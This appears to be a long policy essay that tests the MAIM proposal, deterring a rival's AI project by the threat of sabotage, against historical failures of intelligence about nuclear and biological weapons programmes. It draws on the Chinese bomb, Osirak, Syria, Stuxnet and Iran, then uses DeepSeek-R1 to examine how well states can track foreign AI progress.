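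President Kennedy dreaded a Chinese bomb. One of his officials recalled him musing that an anonymous aeroplane might "take out the Chinese facilities". His administration also worked hard to observe those facilities. CORONA spy satellites had flown only two successful missions before the December 1960 estimate, but they flew 24 more between January 1961 and June 1963. Pilots from Taiwan also flew American U-2 spy planes over some sites, and the satellites could photograph places that the planes could not reach or could reach only with great difficulty.

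The photographs showed analysts where the plants were, but a wrong assumption led them to misjudge what the plants did. Every earlier nuclear power had used plutonium in its first bomb, so they presumed that China would too. When a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou in March 1963, they took it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. Baotou actually made a uranium compound used in enrichment. The material for the first bomb came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans had known about since 1959. American officials judged that the building could hold only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed for weapons-grade uranium, but the plant had produced its first satisfactory batch of enriched uranium by mid-January 1964.

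The same assumption made the final forecast wrong too. Satellite pictures from early August 1964 showed a tower and instruments at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. On 26 August the analysts correctly concluded that this was a test site and that it could be ready within two months. But they expected no test before the end of the year because they believed China had too little plutonium. China tested its bomb seven weeks later. A former State Department specialist remembered an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's leader to expect a test in October, but nobody had treated such reports as decisive.

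Officials had meanwhile studied how to stop the programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed methods that ranged from propaganda and sabotage to blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon, but warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone. A year later Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, examined direct attacks on the nuclear sites. American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy them completely. The CIA had no suitable agents in China, and a hundred commandos from Taiwan could do great damage but not destroy the sites. Johnson also doubted that the United States had found all the targets. He thought a successful attack might delay the programme by four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.

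Johnson thought a team of commandos could conceivably destroy Baotou, the site that the analysts had misidentified. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou standing. Months after Lanzhou had begun production, Johnson described it as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete.

Poor intelligence was only part of the reason for restraint. Johnson, the planner, argued that a nuclear China would remain cautious and that the danger did not justify high military risks. The Soviet Union rebuffed American suggestions of joint action, and President Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, faced an election. At a meeting on 15 September 1964, his senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). They could tolerate the bomb because nobody expected it to give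 China control over everyone else. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would find the planner's advice much harder to accept.

### Osirak and the programme that followed it

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started up. France had supplied the reactor openly, so nobody had needed to discover it. French technicians worked at the site, and inspectors visited from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. They would probably have noticed any serious attempt to divert fuel or make plutonium, according to Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), a reposted opinion piece. Israel was unsure what Iraq intended to do with the reactor later.

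In the fullest reassessment of the raid on Osirak, *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to show that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. It also forced Iraq on to a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. Defenders of the raid usually argue that without it Iraq might have had a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

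According to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), Iraq's new nuclear programme began in September 1981, three months after the Osirak raid, and was well funded and outside the IAEA's view. UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war were surprised at its size and progress, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Outsiders had therefore misjudged the programme for about ten years, even though uranium enrichment needs distinctive equipment that is supposed to reveal a nuclear programme.

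Israel's 1981 raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors visited, and a programme that hardly anyone outside Iraq could see took its place. Saddam Hussein might have started a secret programme even without the raid. The slower route to a bomb may also have mattered, since Iraq's defeat in 1991 ended the effort before it produced a weapon. But it was the war over Kuwait that stopped Iraq, rather than the raid, and Saddam chose when to start that war.

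### A reactor without power lines

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert, near the Euphrates. The US government said nothing about the building's purpose until 24 April 2008, when intelligence officials told reporters that it was a nuclear reactor. The transcript is in FAS's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). VOA reported from the same briefing that Syrian and North Korean officials had begun discussing the reactor as early as 1997, so the project may have been ten years old when Israel bombed it. The reactor had not yet begun operating or been loaded with nuclear material.

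The officials had strong evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor. Its layout resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which made plutonium for that country's weapons. They ruled out a power station because there were no power lines or switching equipment to carry electricity away, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

They had high confidence that North Korea had helped Syria and that the reactor was meant to produce plutonium, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. One reason, 6abc reported, was that the site had no reprocessing plant, which a weapon-maker needs to extract plutonium from used fuel. Israel evidently did not wait to resolve that doubt. A reactor is easiest to bomb before it starts running, because a later attack would scatter radioactive material, so Israel had limited time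 to decide.

After the raid, Syria quickly buried the remains of the reactor. The White House (2008) treated the burial as further proof that the reactor had no peaceful purpose. This inference was reasonable, but the burial also hid the physical evidence that could have settled the question for outsiders. The United States kept its own intelligence secret for seven months, partly to make it easier for Syria not to retaliate, as officials told The Washington Times (2008). Syria did not retaliate, and no replacement reactor has been found. Of all the open attacks in this record, the 2007 raid comes closest to a complete success. Israel had one unfinished building to hit, and the project depended on foreign help that Syria could not easily replace.

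### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, relied on detailed knowledge of the plant. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, while it was under construction, and IAEA inspectors began regular visits the following year. Their reports let outsiders track how many centrifuges it had. These are the fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium used in bombs from the heavier kind. The worm's developers, widely believed to have worked for the United States and Israel, needed finer detail because they programmed it to look for particular industrial controllers and motor drives, arranged as they were at Natanz. Once the worm found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

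In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran took roughly 1,000 of the 9,000 or so centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant out of service, which is the source of the 11 per cent figure that MIRI cites. A Belarusian security company identified the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Iran replaced the damaged machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to its enrichment programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

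The worm did only modest physical damage, so it offers little support for the hope that quiet sabotage could halt an AI project, although MAIM's proponents have used it as a model for this. But it had an advantage over the raid on Osirak, because IAEA inspectors stayed at Natanz and kept counting centrifuges. Iran's rivals could therefore see roughly how much damage the worm had done and how quickly the plant recovered.

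### Iran since the bombing of June 2025

By the spring of 2025, outsiders could see Iran's nuclear material in detail but disagreed about its intentions. The IAEA was inspecting Iranian sites almost every day. It estimated that on 13 June Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* (2025) reports that this was in theory enough for about ten bombs, though the IAEA had also said that it had no sign of a systematic programme to build one.

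That view ended abruptly in June. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the visit never took place because Israel began bombing that morning, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says* (2026). The IAEA's report of November 2026, whose text the Iranian outlet Tabnak (2026) published, gives the rest of the chronology. Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, American forces hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it void on 20 November.

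The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the strikes devastating and thought they had considerably delayed any Iranian bomb. He added that a country with Iran's knowledge could rebuild what it had lost.

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. President Trump had claimed that the 2025 strikes wiped out the nuclear programme, yet he gave preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the main reasons for the new war. More nuclear sites were damaged, and heavy fighting wound down in April without a nuclear agreement. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities, according to Fakti's *IAEA: Iran not restoring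 destroyed nuclear sites* (2026).

Analysts can look for rebuilding of that kind in satellite images, but the images cannot show what has become of a few hundred kilograms of uranium. In mid-November 2026 the IAEA still could not say what the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms was. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports. The agency did not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Its inspectors had visited the power station at Bushehr in September but none of the other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). A failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, as Libnanews' *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections*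 (2026) stresses. But it means that outsiders can no longer tell an idle stock from an active weapons effort, and they need to if they are to act only against a weapons effort.

The United States has turned to other sources, and its State Department now offers a reward of 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer appalling and suggested that it might tempt inspectors to spy. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Whatever the merits of the charge, military action followed IAEA findings twice within about a year, and a government in Iran's position may conclude that openness helps its enemies choose targets. Iran is therefore a difficult example for Hendrycks and Khoja, who liken their scheme to American action against its nuclear programme. They hope that the threat of sabotage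 will lead states to accept inspection, but in Iran inspection had already begun, and the sabotage ended most of it.

### The Soviet biological programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. Over the next few years it greatly enlarged its secret programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, carried out much of the new work. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people in institutes and factories, while the armed forces ran their own laboratories.

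Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of developing biological weapons. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology site. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, while Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Western specialists argued about the cause for more than a decade. Analysts could tell from satellite photographs of the institutes that the Soviet Union was investing heavily in microbiology, but not why, because fermenters, freeze-dryers and sealed laboratories are also used to make vaccines and study disease.

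The scale of the programme became clear only when people who had worked in it talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation, reached the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account led the British and American governments to press Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme, and in January 1991 experts from both countries visited four of the institutes. Their hosts denied having worked on weapons. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

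Nobody tried to sabotage the programme. Even with better intelligence, an attack would have been hard to justify, because a bombed institute might really have been making vaccines. The programme shrank because of diplomatic pressure and the collapse of the state that paid for it.

### The record side by side

Intelligence services could know about a programme for years and still misjudge its progress, so the table gives the lag in learning the fact that mattered most in each case.

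| Programme | Visible signature | Detection lag | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Little from outside; shipments of pure calcium | Programme known early; test traced after 5 days; most probable date almost 4 years too late | Control of uranium ore and exports | Bomb arrived long before the expected date |
| Chinese atomic bomb, 1955–64 | Large plants and a test site | Almost 6 years to a firm estimate; type of bomb misjudged until after the test | Studies of attack; none carried out | China tested unhindered |
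| Iraq's Osirak reactor, to 1981 | Openly purchased reactor | None | Israeli air raid | Reactor destroyed; covert programme began |
| Iraq's covert programme, 1981–91 | Enrichment equipment at concealed sites | About 10 years to learn its full extent | War over Kuwait, then inspections | Programme ended |
| Syrian reactor, to 2007 | Reactor building without power lines | Up to 10 years from the first talks, but before start-up | Israeli air raid | Reactor destroyed; site buried |
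| Natanz, attacked 2009–10 | Known plant under inspection | Exposed during construction | Stuxnet | About 1,000 centrifuges lost; enrichment continued |
| Iran's nuclear sites, from June 2025 | Known plants under inspection | None for the main sites; whereabouts of the uranium unknown since the attack | Israeli and American bombing | Plants wrecked; inspectors shut out of most sites |
| Soviet biological weapons, from the 1970s | Institutes that looked civilian | About 15 years to learn their scale | Diplomatic pressure | Programme acknowledged in 1992 |

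Distinctive facilities and equipment made some programmes easier to sabotage. Israel could destroy two reactors because each was in one place and hard to mistake for anything else, and Stuxnet could target a particular arrangement of machines. But special equipment did not always reveal a programme. Iraq's enrichment effort stayed largely hidden even though it needed such equipment. In China, American intelligence found the right buildings but drew the wrong conclusions about them. Where the equipment also had civilian uses, as in the Soviet biological institutes, photographs revealed even less, and intelligence services had no clear picture until an insider left.

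After attacks on weapons programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, outsiders could see less of what those countries were doing. The governments hid their work, buried the remains or sent inspectors away. This does not always happen, as inspectors stayed in Iran after the Stuxnet cyberattack. After the 1991 Gulf War, the victors could force Iraq to admit inspectors with far wider powers than before, but they had first defeated its army. Nobody could expect to defeat the United States or China in this way without risking nuclear war.

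The eight programmes in the table cannot show how often secret programmes escape notice, because the table can include only those that came to light. It also omits projects that governments quietly abandoned for fear of discovery. Such projects would be evidence for deterrence, but historians find them hard to document.

### Where a software-only loop fits

A software-only loop most resembles the Soviet biological programme. In both, the building looks the same whatever work goes on inside, and the most revealing evidence is in people's heads and private files. If the comparison held fully, rivals would learn of a loop mainly from insiders, years after it began.

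Intelligence services will probably see more of American AI work than they saw of Biopreparat. Biopreparat's staff worked in a closed society and could not easily travel or change employers. American AI researchers move between companies and talk to one another, and their companies sell what they make to the public. Their work also leaves digital records that an intruder can copy in bulk, whereas British intelligence needed Pasechnik to defect. This advantage would shrink if governments moved the work into secure sites and restricted the staff, as the Soviet police did with their physicists in the 1940s.

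The work would also be easier to locate, since frontier data centres are hard to hide. In that respect a loop is closer to the Lanzhou plant, which American officials had photographs of for five years and whose output they still misjudged.

The historical comparison is least reassuring about time. In the nuclear cases, rivals had years to act because builders had to pour concrete, install machines and accumulate material. American analysts misjudged China's progress and still had almost four years to consider a strike. Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion to take months. If he is right, a defector who arrived as late as Pasechnik, or a debate as long as Washington's over China, would leave a saboteur too little time to act.

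Nuclear programmes also end in a test, which other states can detect and take as proof that the bomb works. A laboratory that had completed a loop would not need to announce it, and there would be no radioactive debris for an aircraft to collect. Governments also survived their failures to detect earlier programmes. The United States lived with a Soviet bomb and then a Chinese one, because a state's first few weapons did not put it beyond challenge. Those who fear a decisive strategic advantage think the first superintelligence might put the state that holds it beyond challenge. If they are right, a government that detects a rival's programme late could lose its ability to resist, whereas earlier governments lost money and influence.

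Bombs destroyed the plants that enriched Iran's uranium stock, but the stock may have survived, and nobody outside Iran knows where it is. A copy of a trained AI model would be far easier to hide. Rivals could confirm from the air that the original data centre was destroyed, but they would still have to find out whether a copy existed, who was running it and on what machines. After an attack, the developer would have every reason to hide this.

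## DeepSeek-R1 and the limits of counting chips

American analysts misjudged Stalin's bomb partly because they estimated Soviet progress from Soviet supplies of uranium ore. In AI, the closest equivalent is estimating a rival's progress from its supply of advanced chips, which the United States has tried to keep from China since 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. The release astonished many investors and officials, and critics of MAIM have since cited it to argue that a state cannot follow AI progress by counting hardware.

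### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024, along with a detailed account of its training, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), or just under two months on a cluster of that size.

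R1 followed on 20 January. It was V3 with extra training in reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. DeepSeek then gave its model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct final answers however the model reached them. Over thousands of rounds, the model began to write longer working and revisit its mistakes. The first version trained this way raised its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent.

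The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, against 79.2 per cent for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from a few months earlier. R1 roughly equalled o1 in programming contests but trailed it on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 per cent against 75.7. A later version of the R1 paper gives the hardware and cost of the extra training.

| | V3 | R1, in addition to V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 512 H800s |
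| GPU hours | 2,788,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost at an assumed 2 dollars per GPU hour | 5.576 million dollars | 294,000 dollars |
| Left out | Earlier research and trial runs | Earlier experiments with a smaller model on other chips |

The two main R1 training runs took about 278 hours in total, or less than twelve days. They turned V3, an ordinary language model, into a rival to o1 using only about a twentieth of the computing that had gone into V3.

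### What the cost leaves out

The 5.6 million dollar figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. It does not cover wages, the purchase of a cluster, or the experiments DeepSeek's engineers used to work out how to train the model. Such experiments can use more computing than the final run. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, notes in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 reportedly went to this kind of work.

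Many people nevertheless compared DeepSeek's figure with the billions that American companies were spending on everything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of those companies, objected that DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from that of American AI laboratories, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Readers discussing *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* noted that he put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. When the same kinds of spending are compared, the gap is much smaller than the headlines suggested.

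DeepSeek's supply of chips was also in dispute. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work relied on computing that fully complied with export controls. But in June a senior American official told reporters that DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia (The Japan Times, 2025). If it succeeded, anyone counting only its declared chips would have underestimated its supply.

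American models may have contributed too. The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, suggested DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's output. If so, some of the computing behind DeepSeek's success took place in American data centres, and even a perfect count of the chips in China would have missed it.

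### How markets and officials reacted

On 27 January Nvidia lost more market value in a single day than any company had before, as investors feared that developers would need far fewer of its chips. President Trump said DeepSeek should be a wake-up call for American industry (Fortune, *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call*, 2025). Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (FDD, *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’*, 2025).

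Members of Congress were unsure what had happened. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed. According to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, Senator John Cornyn thought that China might be lying or have found a technique that needed fewer chips and less electricity. Those two possibilities would call for very different responses.

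DeepSeek had let anyone download R1, so outsiders could quickly answer Warner's question about its power by testing it. Cornyn's question about how the company had made it was harder to answer. Five months later, American officials were still disputing how much DeepSeek owed to smuggled chips and American technology. A government choosing between sabotage and restraint would have wanted the answer much sooner.

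### A failure of intelligence or of attention

American intelligence agencies may have failed to warn their government about DeepSeek. Senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, infers from this that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. It blames a focus on traditional security threats, which still occupied most intelligence staff, and bureaucratic rules that made it hard for analysts to consult American technology companies. The inference is plausible, but the agencies' reports are secret, and they may have given a warning that policymakers ignored.

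Katrina Mulligan works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials. She has said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including National Security Council staff, that it believed OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI had estimated its lead accurately but had expected an American company to close the gap first. A government with the same expectations that planned to sabotage the next competitor would have had the timing right but monitored the wrong laboratories.

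The other reading is that the evidence was public but few people in government paid attention to it. Chinese newspapers and websites had run detailed profiles of DeepSeek since 2023 that described its ambition to build human-level AI. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, had written about the company several times. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

DeepSeek had also explained its methods. V3 is efficient partly because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are active for any one word. DeepSeek had already described this design, which it used in its previous model, V2. It had also published R1's training algorithm in 2024. The V3 report mentioned R1 by name nearly a month before R1's release, because DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

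Amodei adds that the savings were close to an existing trend. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, so he would have expected a model equal to the previous year's leading American ones to cost three or four times less by then. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two, which brings the expected saving to about eightfold, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. He told ChinaTalk that the people who were shocked had not been following the field and had missed many earlier steps.

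Amodei competes with DeepSeek, and he made this argument while calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The case for controls is easier to make if DeepSeek has done nothing remarkable with the chips it has. His calculation also concerns V3's cost and does not explain how DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning so soon. The second reading still has better support, because the documents were public and nobody has identified a secret that American spies needed to steal to predict R1.

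The clues look more obvious in hindsight than they were, since DeepSeek was one of many Chinese AI companies with large ambitions. The difficulty was in selecting and interpreting evidence, as it was when the CIA knew about the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld and explained them away. A few analysts who understood the papers and whom senior officials trusted might have solved this problem, but more satellites or agents would not have.

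### When the better model uses less computing

DeepSeek drew attention to how much capability a developer could get from modest hardware. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a few months later in August 2025, gave another reason not to judge a model by how much computing went into training it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. This is an estimate, because OpenAI had not published the figures.

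Epoch attributes the drop to the same kind of reasoning training that DeepSeek used for R1. Developers had previously used about a hundred times as much computing on pre-training as on later training. From around September 2024, new methods made later training far more productive, so developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now spend only $20 million on pre-training, with later training still at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test.

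OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time and experimentation while OpenAI was under heavy pressure from competitors. OpenAI therefore trained a smaller model as far as it could.

A rival that sabotaged the biggest training run could have hit the wrong project. If it had ranked OpenAI's projects by the size of their final training runs, it would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, and it might have made similar mistakes across the industry. According to Epoch, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold each year. Some of those largest runs did not produce clearly better models.

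A count of all the chips a company owns would have been less misleading. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch also expected the smaller training runs to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Hardware still limits what a developer can do, but better methods raise that limit, and a chip count does not show how close the developer is to it.

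Some people in Washington also drew the wrong conclusion from GPT-5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that officials were rapidly deciding that the model was a failure and that AI would not improve much further. His account is partisan, but if it is right, officials overreacted to a Chinese model that was close to the trend and then dismissed an American model that was among the best available, even though they could examine both.

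### Arnold's four problems

DeepSeek is the main real-world example in Arnold's critique of MAIM, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025. He identifies four obstacles to watching a rival's progress towards superintelligence. The first concerns what states measure. He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. He wants intelligence agencies to track those too, along with talent and energy.

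Arnold's two examples of error fit this concern. Analysts who mistake a stockpile of chips for a dash rely too much on hardware, and agencies that miss a new architecture watch too little besides hardware. But algorithms are normally harder to observe than buildings, since they exist in files and researchers' heads. DeepSeek was an exception because it published its methods, while its chip count remained in dispute. Arnold's wider list of indicators would have helped in that case, but would help much less against a company that had stopped publishing.

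He also expects progress to come in bursts, and doubts that espionage and verification could keep up with a sudden breakthrough. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. R1 offers some support for the worry about bursts, because its main training runs took less than twelve days on a quarter as many chips as V3's. A foreign agency watching the electricity use of Chinese data centres would have had little chance of noticing these runs. But the full project took much longer, because DeepSeek first had to build V3 and test its method on a smaller model. Spies inside the company would have had months to learn of it.

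Arnold also expects development to spread across many laboratories, some with several sites. He counts at least a dozen in the United States working on frontier models, and more in allied countries. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because American laboratories are poorly protected and open societies are easier to spy on. Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens much more freely. The United States' one advantage is that leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models.

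Private investigators can at least find the buildings. A report by Strider, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, gave the addresses, capacity and operators of 207 Chinese AI data centres, according to The Washington Times. Such a list would be very useful to someone planning airstrikes, but they could not have learned from it that DeepSeek, a hedge fund's AI company, was about to catch up with OpenAI. Dispersal matters less if only the largest clusters can produce superintelligence, because a government could then concentrate on their few owners, but R1 is a reason not to assume this too early.

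Finally, spying can itself make matters worse. States might not tolerate the espionage that MAIM requires, and Arnold recalls that bungled spying missions during the Cold War nearly caused dangerous escalation. An agent who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal what it has learned, which would help the agent's own country catch up. Such theft might calm a state that feared being left behind, but it would give the leading state a strong reason to shut foreigners out, and both would then see less of each other's progress.

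Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. American sceptics suspected DeepSeek of doing partly the opposite, by exaggerating its efficiency. But a company that understates its chips to look efficient also hides how much computing power it has. Foreign analysts could not tell from DeepSeek's efficiency claim alone whether it was a boast, a cover for smuggling or the truth.

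### Whether every race has the same problem

Hendrycks and Khoja think the poor visibility that Arnold describes is a problem of the race to superintelligence, not of MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute Abecassis's suggestion that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks. They say most projections allow months to years between its start and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proves wrong, they would use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier red line.

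They are probably right that every such race carries a risk of mistaken attacks. But MAIM also needs visibility for deterrence, because the threat of sabotage works only on a would-be racer who expects to be discovered. Even if poor visibility is nobody's fault, it may keep rivals from detecting the project they would need to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a developer never knows exactly what foreign spies have seen, and that this uncertainty may be enough to make it cautious. This is reasonable if laboratories are as easy to penetrate as the two believe. It would be less persuasive to a developer that had tightened its security and remembered that Washington overlooked DeepSeek while the company was publishing its work.

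### A company that was not hiding

DeepSeek is weak evidence about a secret dash, because it gave its model away and published papers on how it worked. It was also reproducing something OpenAI had already shown to be possible, which is easier than doing it first. Amodei estimated that V3 performed about as well as American models that were seven to ten months older. R1 roughly equalled a model that OpenAI was already selling. Neither gave China anything like a decisive strategic advantage, and no government is known to have considered sabotage in response.

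A secret laboratory would have given American agencies no papers to read and no model to test. But they might have tried harder to watch it than they did to watch DeepSeek, since they had little reason in 2024 to treat a chatbot company as a military threat. Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

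## Automated AI research on hardware a rival already has

Flyorov could infer a secret project because physicists who used to publish had stopped. A company that automated its AI research might not give even that clue, since it could keep selling chatbots and releasing modest improvements while doing the important work internally.

A developer might use several large data centres to serve customers, train new models and run its researchers' experiments. If its managers then decide to let AI systems do the research, they can start a software-only loop by moving machines from customers and human-led projects to AI researchers, without ordering chips or putting up buildings. A foreign intelligence service would want to know when the loop began and how far it had got.

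### What each kind of intelligence could show

The table follows the developer from AI-assisted research to a finished model far better than anything on sale.

| Source | While AI assists human researchers | Once AI runs the research | Once a far better model exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction | No change | No change, unless the developer fortifies the site |
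| Power and chip-trade data | Size of the site and rough number of chips | Perhaps a different daily pattern of power use; no new orders | Nothing until the developer expands |
| Intercepted communications | Staff discussing tools and results | Less talk about research; managers reassigning machines | Briefings to officials, new secrecy rules |
| Cyber intrusion | Code, internal messages, machine schedules | Share of tasks and chips that AI handles | Test scores, perhaps the model itself |
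| Human sources | How useful staff find AI | Whether managers let AI choose the experiments | What leaders plan to do with the model |
| Public releases | Products, papers, company statistics | Perhaps tighter limits on customers | Only what the company chooses to release |

The service would probably know about the data centres long before the loop began. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite images to reveal even undeclared ones, and power contracts and chip sales would give an idea of their size. This evidence would show that a facility exists and how much it could compute, but not what it is computing.

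Power readings could give a rival a little more information. Customers' demand rises and falls with the working day, while a big training run makes thousands of chips work and pause together, which can cause rapid swings in a site's electricity use. An intelligence service that had tapped the local grid operator's measurements might notice that a data centre's power use no longer followed the working day. It would then know that the developer had moved machines from customers to research or training, as it might before any new release. The service could not tell from the readings whether a person or an AI had designed the experiments.

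The developer in this example has stopped ordering chips, so an analyst who judges progress by chip-trade data might wrongly conclude that it has run short of money or ideas.

Intercepted communications would be most useful early on. Human researchers email, complain and arrange meetings, often over networks that a foreign service can tap. AI systems doing research exchange messages inside the data centre, so the service can intercept less as they take over more of the work. It might still pick up messages from managers reassigning machines or customers complaining about lower usage limits.

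An intruder inside the company's network would see far more, because AI agents, which carry out tasks with computer tools, leave logs of much of what they do. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anyone able to read such logs could work out how much of the research AI was doing and roughly how well it was going. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone, or in the office messaging service Slack, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A developer that feared spies could move its logs to machines with no outside connection, but this would slow its staff down.

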